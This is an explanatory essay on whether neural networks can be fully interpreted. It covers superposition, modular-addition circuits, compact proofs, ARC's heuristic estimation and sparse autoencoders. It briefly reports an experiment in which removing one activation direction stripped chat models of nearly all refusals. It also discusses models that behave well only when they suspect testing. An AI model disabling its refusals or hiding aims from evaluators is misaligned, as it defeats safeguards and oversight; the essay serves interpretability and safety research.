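# Why neural networks may be inherently hard to interpret, and whether non-neural AI designs could be more transparent

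## The argument that trained networks cannot be fully explained

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a machine-learning system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Most of the systems they study are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers don't choose the weights. An automatic procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the program performs well, leaving its developers with a working program they cannot read. Some researchers expect patient study to make such networks intelligible. Others argue that a trained network holds so much accidental detail that no full explanation could be short enough for a person to use, and that anyone who needs a trustworthy system should build it from readable parts.

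### How a network gets its weights

A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. Large language models have billions or even trillions of weights. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* recounts, nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance, so developers start with random ones.

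Training then lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the rule in one line:

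new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of those sensitivities, one per weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. Anyone who has the model can record every weight and activation, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. Layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head can carry a name from early in a sentence to the position where the model has to produce it.

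A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture or the language of a sentence being French. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticize researchers for using the word to mean both the property and the internal pattern that represents it. Below, it means the property. The internal pattern is usually a direction, which is a particular combination of activations that the network adds in more or less strongly. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. In an image classifier, a circuit might combine detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars.

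### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron often does not stand for a single feature, which makes it harder to interpret. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that compress a list of feature values into a shorter list and then try to recover the original.

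Take three features, A, B and C, each either absent (0) or present (1), and only two hidden numbers to store them in. The network could give A and B a dimension each and drop C. Or it could keep all three, as arrows of length 1 pointing out from the centre at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−1/2, √3/2)  C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of two arrows (multiply the matching coordinates, then add) measures how much they overlap. For A and B it is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2, and the other pairs give the same result. The network stores an input by adding the arrows of the features present. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow and applying the ReLU (the bias is zero here).

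With A alone present, the stored point is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the input exactly. With A and B both present, the stored point is (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU correctly sets C to zero, but A and B come out at half strength because each lowers the other's reading by 1/2, an effect called interference. With all three present, the arrows cancel, so the network cannot distinguish this input from an empty one.

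Whether keeping C reduces the error depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of cases. The average squared error is then about 0.004 if C is kept and 0.05 if it is dropped. If each feature is present half the time, keeping C gives the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, which represented only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were nearly always active, and more when the features were rare.

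The first hidden number in the example is 1 for A and −1/2 for B or C, so it responds to all three. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic, and superposition would explain why such neurons exist. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and researchers still dispute how much single neurons in large models mix unrelated things.

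### Three meanings of noise

People who doubt that networks can be explained often say that networks are full of noise. "Noise" can mean at least three things, and the argument for pessimism is different for each.

*Interference*, the overlap just described, also affects the connections between layers. If two layers both store their features in superposition, many of the measured connections between their features exist only because the arrows overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these "essentially noise". When they trained two small networks from different random starts, only the useful connections matched. But interference can also help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. The reading for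 a feature is its own value, scaled, plus the sum of every other active feature's value times the dot product of the two arrows. If two features tend to occur together and their arrows point in similar directions, that sum makes the reading more accurate. For example, "December" improves the network's reading of "Christmas". An analyst who deletes all overlap as noise will therefore sometimes delete part of the computation.

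*Accidental structure* is whatever the random starting weights and the order of training leave behind in a network. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey how a training run's history shapes its result, including through the order of the data and the running averages that training software keeps between steps. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found one such trace. They trained a small Llama language model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another, with made-up names in place of the real ones. A simple classifier could then use the model's activations to tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. They then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets shuffled together, which did not reward keeping the distinction. Accuracy fell only to about 63%, where guessing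 would score 50%. They suggest that the distinction persists because nothing in gradient descent pushes the model to remove a distinction that does not hurt its performance.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and reports that their large-scale organisation is strikingly similar. This fits with the results above if chance affects only the fine detail. But investigators partly decide what counts as fine detail. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the study of training, point out that averaging a finding over several seeds already treats the differences between them as noise.

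The *unexplained remainder* is whatever the network does that an explanation fails to predict, so it depends on the explanation as well as the network. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) gives an example from medical diagnosis. A research team trained networks so that a decision tree, a short branching list of questions, could imitate their outputs. On one task the tree agreed with its network in 85–90% of cases. In the other 10–15% it gave the opposite answer, so it can't explain the network's output in those cases. A better explanation would shrink the remainder without changing the network's weights. A large remainder therefore doesn't prove that the network is disorderly, because the explanation may be poor.

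### What would count as an explanation

The decision tree is a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning one produced after training for a model that wasn't designed to be understood. Mechanistic interpretability is also post-hoc, but it examines a trained network's internal parts, not only its outputs, to work out what computation the network performs. The alternative is a model that is *interpretable by design*, meaning that its builders constrain its form from the start so that people can follow it.

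An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model actually computes. This is close to the definition of "explanatory faithfulness" in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Matching the model's outputs is not enough, because a decision tree that always gave the same outputs as a network might still compute them differently. An explanation is *complete* if it accounts for everything the network computes on the whole range of inputs it is supposed to cover. A correct account of one circuit is faithful but far from complete. The full list of weights is both faithful and complete but useless to a human reader, so the dispute is about explanations shorter than the network itself.

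A model is *transparent* if a person can follow, from its own parts, how it reaches its outputs, even if this isn't obvious at a glance. Flint compares a hammer, which people understand on sight, with a 3D printer, which they understand with the help of a manual. Flint asks only that the manual be accurate and that the builders design the machine so that such a manual can be written. Size also matters, because a list of a million plain rules may be opaque as a whole even though each line is readable.

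### The premises

Pieced together from several writers, the argument against full explanation runs like this:

1. Training selects weights for low loss and not for readability.
2. Many different settings of the weights reach about the same loss.
3. Chance therefore helps to decide which setting a run ends in, and the network contains structure for which nobody could state a reason.
4. A complete explanation would have to cover that structure too, so it would be about as long as the network.

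The claim about selection comes from Flint, who contrasts design, in which engineers build something from parts they understand, with search, in which a procedure tries out candidates and keeps whatever scores best. Designers repeatedly divide their work into parts they can describe simply and accurately, such as a function that sorts a list or an engine that turns the wheels. Search does not require such descriptions. Flint imagines someone who trains a network to sort whole numbers and sees it pass every test. He would not trust lives to that network without first taking it apart, because some list will always be longer than any list in the tests. A sorting program written by a person, by contrast, can be taken apart into the pieces its author designed.

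To support the claim, he argues that most possible working Python programs are tangled, so a process that does not aim for order will almost always produce a tangled one. This is the weaker part of his case, because gradient descent does not pick programs at random. Prieto and colleagues found that a mild penalty on large weights, which is common in training, led their networks to cluster words by meaning, although nobody had set this as a goal. Training can therefore produce order as a by-product, and experiments are needed to find out how much a given network has.

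The evidence is now strong for the claim that many settings fit equally well. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads, that differed only in the random seed. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs once. To find the heads responsible, they replaced a head's output with its output on a different sentence and checked whether the model's answer switched to match. All ten models were 91–99% accurate. Replacing the output of a single head was enough to switch the answer in two models, while four models required two heads, three required three, and the smallest set they found for the last had five. The mechanism also changed within a run. In the run they followed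 most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward, while the share of prompts on which replacing the best single head's output switched the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

The same premise can also support the other side. Flint reports an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that if a great many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple enough to read, so it makes sense to look for it. Having many solutions helps someone who is free to choose among them, even though it is a problem for someone who has to explain whichever one training happened to produce.

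The premise that some structure exists without a reason is ambiguous, because "reason" can mean a cause or a function. The leftover trace in the Llama experiment has a cause that Krasheninnikov and colleagues could state in a sentence, but it has no apparent function. The interference connections are similar. They exist because the features overlap and, according to Olah and colleagues, they do nothing to lower the loss. An explanation might therefore cover a large amount of detail by saying that it is residue and can be ignored. Olah and colleagues think this is probably right for questions about a system's aims, but they are not fully convinced. They note a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a network fail. They suggest that whether such connections can be ignored could determine whether it is possible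 to analyse whole networks at all.

The remaining problem is that a complete explanation may be too long for a person to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare two games. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows a short list of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect most of what an intelligent system knows to resemble Go. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them and that a famous song has red ones, but no principle generates these facts. The code that trains a network can be under 100 lines long, while the trained network contains millions of numbers learned from the world. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), writing in the online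 magazine AI Frontiers, also doubt that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a human to grasp.

But this is a different reason for length from the one in the premises. Flint's tangle is an accident of the method that a better method might avoid, whereas the balloons are among the world's many particulars. If those particulars are the main reason networks are long, a system built from readable parts would need them too, and the essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* suggests that any equally capable model would be just as opaque. How much of a network's length comes from each source is an empirical question, and the case for readable designs depends heavily on the answer. Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility that someone would find a compact language for describing trained networks or prove that none exists. Theorists have since proved formal hardness results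 for particular kinds of explanation.

### Cars and elephants

In *Cars and Elephants*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger (2022) applies doubts like these to the choice of how to build safe AI. He asks the reader to imagine wanting a safe vehicle and having a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. One could repair the car, or study the elephant and tinker with it until it behaved predictably. Mechanistic interpretability corresponds to working on the elephant. The car stands for systems that people assemble from modules, probabilistic programs and formal methods, roughly the programme of the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

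The analogy rests on a dilemma about whether simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour. If they do, Krueger sees no reason why extracting them from a trained network should be easier than engineering with them directly. If they do not, Krueger argues, interpretability will not deliver safe and competitive systems either. Krueger called the argument "handwavy" and said the post took about an hour to write. A short sequel, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, restates the contrast as one between engineering and reverse engineering.

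The commenters on the post mostly objected to the car analogy. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wrote that nobody has even a broken car, only something closer to two toddlers in a car costume, and that people study the elephant to learn the mechanics a car would need. The commenter LawrenceC agreed that an account of a powerful language model probably cannot be faithful, complete and understandable to humans all at once, but added that nobody knew how to hand-build a system that could do what GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, could do. Koen Holtman agreed with Krueger. He compared a trained network to a program that an amateur had tweaked until it passed every test, and said that software engineers who care about provable safety gave up long ago on proving such programs safe after the fact.

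Wentworth's objection seems the strongest of these, because the dilemma leaves out the possibility that simple principles exist but nobody knows them yet. Trained networks might be the easiest place to find them. Krueger replied that interpretability methods would then have to do even more, teaching users the principles as well as detecting misbehaviour.

### How much understanding a check needs

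Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, broadly agreed with Krueger's post but thought it addressed the wrong goal. He wrote that it was an argument against comprehensive reverse engineering, while most uses of interpretability need far less. Researchers would not need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word to get some signal on whether it is lying. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, similarly thought it would be a massive win if researchers could trace any given behaviour to a few understandable pieces and see how they fit together, even if nobody could have designed or assembled those pieces by hand.

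Under this reply, trained networks cannot be fully explained, but that doesn't matter much. Krueger granted that partial knowledge yields some signal but doubted that it yields enough. He thought that knowing whether a model is lying probably does require knowing how it picks between "is" and "was". Scott Emmons, another commenter, raised a similar objection to the hope of guaranteeing limits on what an AI might do without understanding all of it. He asked how anyone would know that the part they had not understood would not break the guarantee.

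Experiments by He and colleagues tested whether removing one particular direction from the residual stream would stop five chat models from refusing harmful requests. For each model, 120 to 200 trials were enough to establish that it would, with a fixed limit on the chance of error. The models refused 65–91% of harmful requests before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward. The experiments didn't require a full account of the networks, so Greenblatt and Nanda are right that some safety-relevant facts can be established with little work.

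However, the facts that are easy to prove are claims that something exists. One example is enough to prove that some direction controls refusal, but proving that no smaller set of attention heads performs a given function requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues needed about a thousand trials per model to rule out all the single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all the pairs. Emmons's worry is about claims of this second kind. Showing that nothing in a network works to deceive its users would require ruling out far more than pairs of attention heads.

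## A small network that learned modular addition

A tiny network that does only one kind of arithmetic should be among the easiest trained networks to explain fully. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and recovered the algorithm it had learned.

The task was addition modulo 113. The network received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output their sum, minus 113 if the sum was 113 or more, much as 10 + 3 gives 1 on a clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It was a single-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons.

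### Addition by rotation

The network first places each number a on a circle, representing it by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a fixed angle. It uses several values of w at once, mainly 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. With k = 14, adding 1 to a number moves its point 14/113 of the way around the circle, or about 44.6 degrees. After 113 steps the point has made exactly 14 full turns and is back where it began, so the numbers wrap around at 113, as the task requires.

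The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values together, following the school identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Last, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns.

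Take 100 + 50, which is 150, or 37 modulo 113, and use only k = 14. The number 100 sits at 140.2 degrees, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The number 50 sits at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864

sine of the sum = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

That is the point at 210.3 degrees, which is also the angle for 37, so the score for 37 is 0.864² + 0.504² = 1. The score for 38 is 0.71.

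On this circle, 29 and 45 are next to 37 and score 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose one of them instead. The network avoids this by adding the scores from all five frequencies. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer, which is called constructive interference, and partly cancel elsewhere. If the five waves count equally, the total is 5 at 37, where they all peak, but only about 1.4 at 29 and 45, where two of them are negative. The real network weights some waves more heavily than others.

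### Deleting everything else

Nanda and colleagues might have read this neat explanation into the network, so they tested it by deleting whatever it left out. They broke the network's outputs down into waves, kept only those at the key frequencies and set the rest to zero. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that it assigned almost all of the probability to the right answer. Removing the other waves lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

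The outputs depend on ten directions in the neurons' activations, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency. The loss halved when the researchers kept only these directions and rose to 5.27 when they removed them. Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without those directions did worse than blind guessing. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

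The unexplained part of the network therefore slightly hurt its performance, and the explanation covers nearly everything that matters. This is strong evidence against the idea that every trained network is too tangled to explain.

The training run helps to explain why the network was so clean. The network first memorised the training examples, and for thousands of passes through the data it got those right and nearly everything else wrong. The rotation circuit formed gradually during this period, but accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as the memorised solution disappeared. This late jump is called grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the memorised part as "noise" that hampers the general algorithm until training removes it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed it, and without some such penalty the networks did not grok at all.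 Apparently no such pressure acted on the leftover trace in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' Llama model.

The network was also easier to analyze because it had only one task, the mathematics it used was already in textbooks, and the researchers could run it on every possible input. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many of them used something other than the rotation method, which they call the clock. Their other algorithm, the pizza, also places the numbers on a circle but takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles.

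A clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. The pairs 1 and 5, and 2 and 4, both add up to 6, and both midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9, on the side nearer 3. The pair 8 and 10 adds up to 18, which is 6 on a clock, and its midpoint lies on the same line, on the side nearer 9. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10.

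That weakness shows up in the scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Unlike a clock network, a pizza network is therefore less confident about some sums than others, depending on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the two apart. In a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the resulting outputs with each formula. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy and three together gave 91%, because circles with different frequencies give weak outputs for different pairs of inputs.

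The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily. When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, the learned algorithm changed quite sharply from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the change happened at a higher attention strength.

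These two algorithms don't describe every network. By a strict cutoff, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% did with two to four layers. The other networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later analysis.

So even on a task with a textbook solution, an explanation that is true of one network may be false of the next, and accuracy alone will not reveal the difference. The pizza algorithm is as readable as the clock algorithm once someone has found it, so this variety adds work more than it creates a barrier in principle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm lies behind the variety. If it does, researchers could state once what all the networks have in common, though they would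 still have to check how each network carries it out. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still an open question whether researchers should expect a network to have a single correct description at all.

### Explanations as short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an explanation of a network to prove that the network is accurate, which is a stricter test than deletion.

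Such a proof establishes a lower bound, meaning the network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least that high. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding of the network and becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than running every input and still gives a bound close to the true accuracy.

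They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in the random seed, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. Unlike the modular-addition networks, all 151 used the same method. A single attention head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whichever number gets the most. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 41, for example, 41 dominates the output.

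Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. The table shows four of these strategies, with averages over the 151 networks.

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
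| Treat attention and copying separately, and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | about 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof works because attention produces a weighted average. If the network answers correctly on the simple lists built from a given list's numbers, it must also answer correctly on that list. This small amount of understanding cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The reduction in work is greater for larger tasks. For lists of 20 numbers, running the network on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the same strategy guaranteed 88% accuracy in under two minutes.

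Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. The bound therefore measures how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations produced by any method. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to networks trained on modular addition. They left open whether it can scale to large models, which they think depends mostly on whether interpretability itself can.

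### Why small errors add up

The explanation used to prove the bounds is right about the main mechanism, but the bounds are weak because it leaves parts of the network unexplained. In a deletion test, researchers can set those parts to zero or to their average. A proof has to hold whatever those parts do, so Gross and colleagues had to assume the values that would hurt the network's performance most.

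Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small contributions to a score, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number, so it is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If all the signs agree, the size of the total is 100. Someone who has not checked the signs has to allow for an error of 100, and checking them means examining the details the explanation was meant to leave out.

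In the number-comparing networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. For one network, Gross and colleagues separated the orderly part of each matrix from the rest and asked how far the leftover parts, multiplied together, could shift one number's score relative to another's. Multiplying them out shows that the true maximum is less than 1.85. By their figures, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the leftover parts are too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers' scores.

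However, multiplying out the matrices is the step that takes the most computation, and the methods that need less gave much larger limits. One method finds the most that each of the four leftover matrices can stretch any input, then multiplies those four maximums together, which gives 43. Another method, used in the last proof in the table, gives 97, which would be enough to confuse numbers 13 apart. A cruder measure of each matrix's size gives 2,732, about six times the whole distance from 0 to 63.

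The leftover matrices look like random noise. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such noise doesn't build up from one layer to the next, only thousands of particular numbers that happen not to line up. This is a concrete version of the argument that complete explanations must be long. The network's accuracy depends on a fact about its accidental structure, and nobody knows how to establish that fact with much less computation than working through the numbers. The problem appears even in a one-layer network with a single attention head and no ReLU neurons, so it will probably be worse in deeper networks.

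### Presuming that noise is noise

Gross and colleagues suggested estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, had already started on this. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) sought a general method for estimating quantities that nobody can yet calculate exactly. They start by treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 10,000 contributions above, this rule gives an estimated total of 0, with a likely error of about 1. An explanation doesn't have to derive the fact that the signs don't line up, because that is assumed by default. It only has to describe the structure, meaning the places where the default fails.

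Mathematicians already reason like this informally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites an argument by Tao that uses the same presumption to support the ABC conjecture in number theory. The main problem Christiano and colleagues left open is whether any formal version could accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* gave the programme a benchmark by proposing the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture about estimating a network's average output. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. According to the conjecture, every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The algorithm may run the network on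 some inputs, but it can't rely on untested inputs being similar to tested ones.

One of ARC's examples shows what an explanation should include and what it can treat as chance. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. It outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, though a quick estimate gives 50%. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits have no effect, but not a reason for the 49%, since there is none. The algorithm finds that figure by running the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only some of them, it assumes that half of the rest give a 1.

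Researchers hope that understanding a network's structure will let them estimate the chance of disasters too rare to appear in testing. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million, its chance is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to observe it. Someone who knew that it required these three events could estimate their chances separately with about three million trials in total.

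### What the presumption gives up

The clearest loss in replacing proofs with heuristic estimates is certainty. A compact proof's bound may be weak, but it is true, while a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if the parts it presumes independent are related. ARC accepts this and answers with another conjecture, that every such failure has a structural reason that someone could add to the explanation. Simon and colleagues make a similar trade in their case for a theory of deep learning, which they expect to favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. This trade is easier to accept in a science of training than in a safety guarantee, which has to cover the worst case.

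ARC also gives up the goal of producing explanations that people can understand. It expects that its explanations, written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, may be as large as the networks and as incomprehensible to people. They could be faithful, and complete apart from the randomness, without making the network transparent. Success would support the claim that trained networks have explanations, but not the hope that people could read them.

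The results so far mostly concern untrained networks. By late 2025 ARC had a method that matched random sampling on simple networks with random weights, and partial results for networks in which only the final layer had been trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by an ARC researcher, reports an algorithm for the random-weight case that is more efficient than sampling. The researcher concedes that ARC has no clear definition of the reasoning it wants from its algorithms, and that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and feed it to an estimator. The researcher writes that continued failure to find such an example "will be a huge red flag".

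The presumption of independence is also safest for random weights, because nothing has selected them. Training does select weights, and it might favour a model that behaves well only while its inputs suggest it will be tested. In such a model, parts that look harmless individually could together cause harm. ARC plans to watch the whole training run and record structure as it forms, since afterwards it may be too well hidden to find. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that the explainer would have to describe a hidden aim, which contributes nothing to the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that also contribute nothing. Nobody has yet shown how a method could distinguish the two. In a 2026 reply, ARC said only that it now has much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions.

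In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so gradient descent could search for both. The director thinks the second is less than 50% likely to be true, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

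## Sparse autoencoders and the part of the network they leave unexplained

Nanda and colleagues could compare their small network with textbook formulas, but the features of a language model aren't known in advance, so researchers need a method for finding them. Since 2023 a leading method has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to reconstruct a network's activations from a few active features at a time. The reconstruction is inexact, and its error roughly measures how much of the network the SAE leaves unexplained.

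### How an SAE works

An SAE takes the activations from one place in a network, often the residual stream at one layer, as a list of numbers x. Its encoder converts x into a much longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents. Its decoder has one arrow, d, for each latent. It rebuilds the activations by adding up the arrows, each multiplied by its latent's value. Leaving out a constant, the two steps are:

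z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one feature, and that its arrow will be the direction in which the network stores that feature. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the value of every active latent, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents at once, and they would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

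Suppose an SAE has learned the three arrows from the earlier example of superposition, A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2) and C = (−1/2, −√3/2). If feature B is present at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). Their dot products with the three arrows are −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU leaves 0, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × B, which matches the activations exactly, so with λ = 0.4 the loss is just the penalty, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An SAE whose arrows pointed straight left and straight up would also rebuild the activations exactly, but it would need two latents, at 1 and 1.73, and its loss would be 1.09. The penalty therefore makes the loss lower for the arrow that matches the feature.

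The penalty also pushes the SAE to underestimate how strongly features are present. Lowering B's latent from 2 to 1.8 adds 0.04 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.08, so training favors the lower value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input, a design called TopK.

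### Why researchers turned to SAEs

If neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, a readable list of features has to be longer than the list of neurons, and an SAE can produce such a list without labelled examples. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Early work on small models found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among other things. Within a year, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 SAE had 16 million latents.

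In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and then verify safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. Such a list would resolve Emmons's worry about the part of a network that nobody has understood, but only if it left out nothing important.

### Converting the error into compute

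To find out how much an SAE leaves out, researchers can put its rebuilt activations into the network in place of the real ones and measure how much worse the network predicts text. Many papers report the result as the percentage of loss recovered. This compares the SAE with the drastic step of setting all the activations at that point to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

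Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the residual stream set to zero is 12.0, and the loss with the SAE is 2.2. The SAE has recovered 98% of the loss. This figure makes the SAE look better than it is, because setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model and almost anything scores well against that baseline. A much weaker language model with a loss of 3.0 would score 90%.

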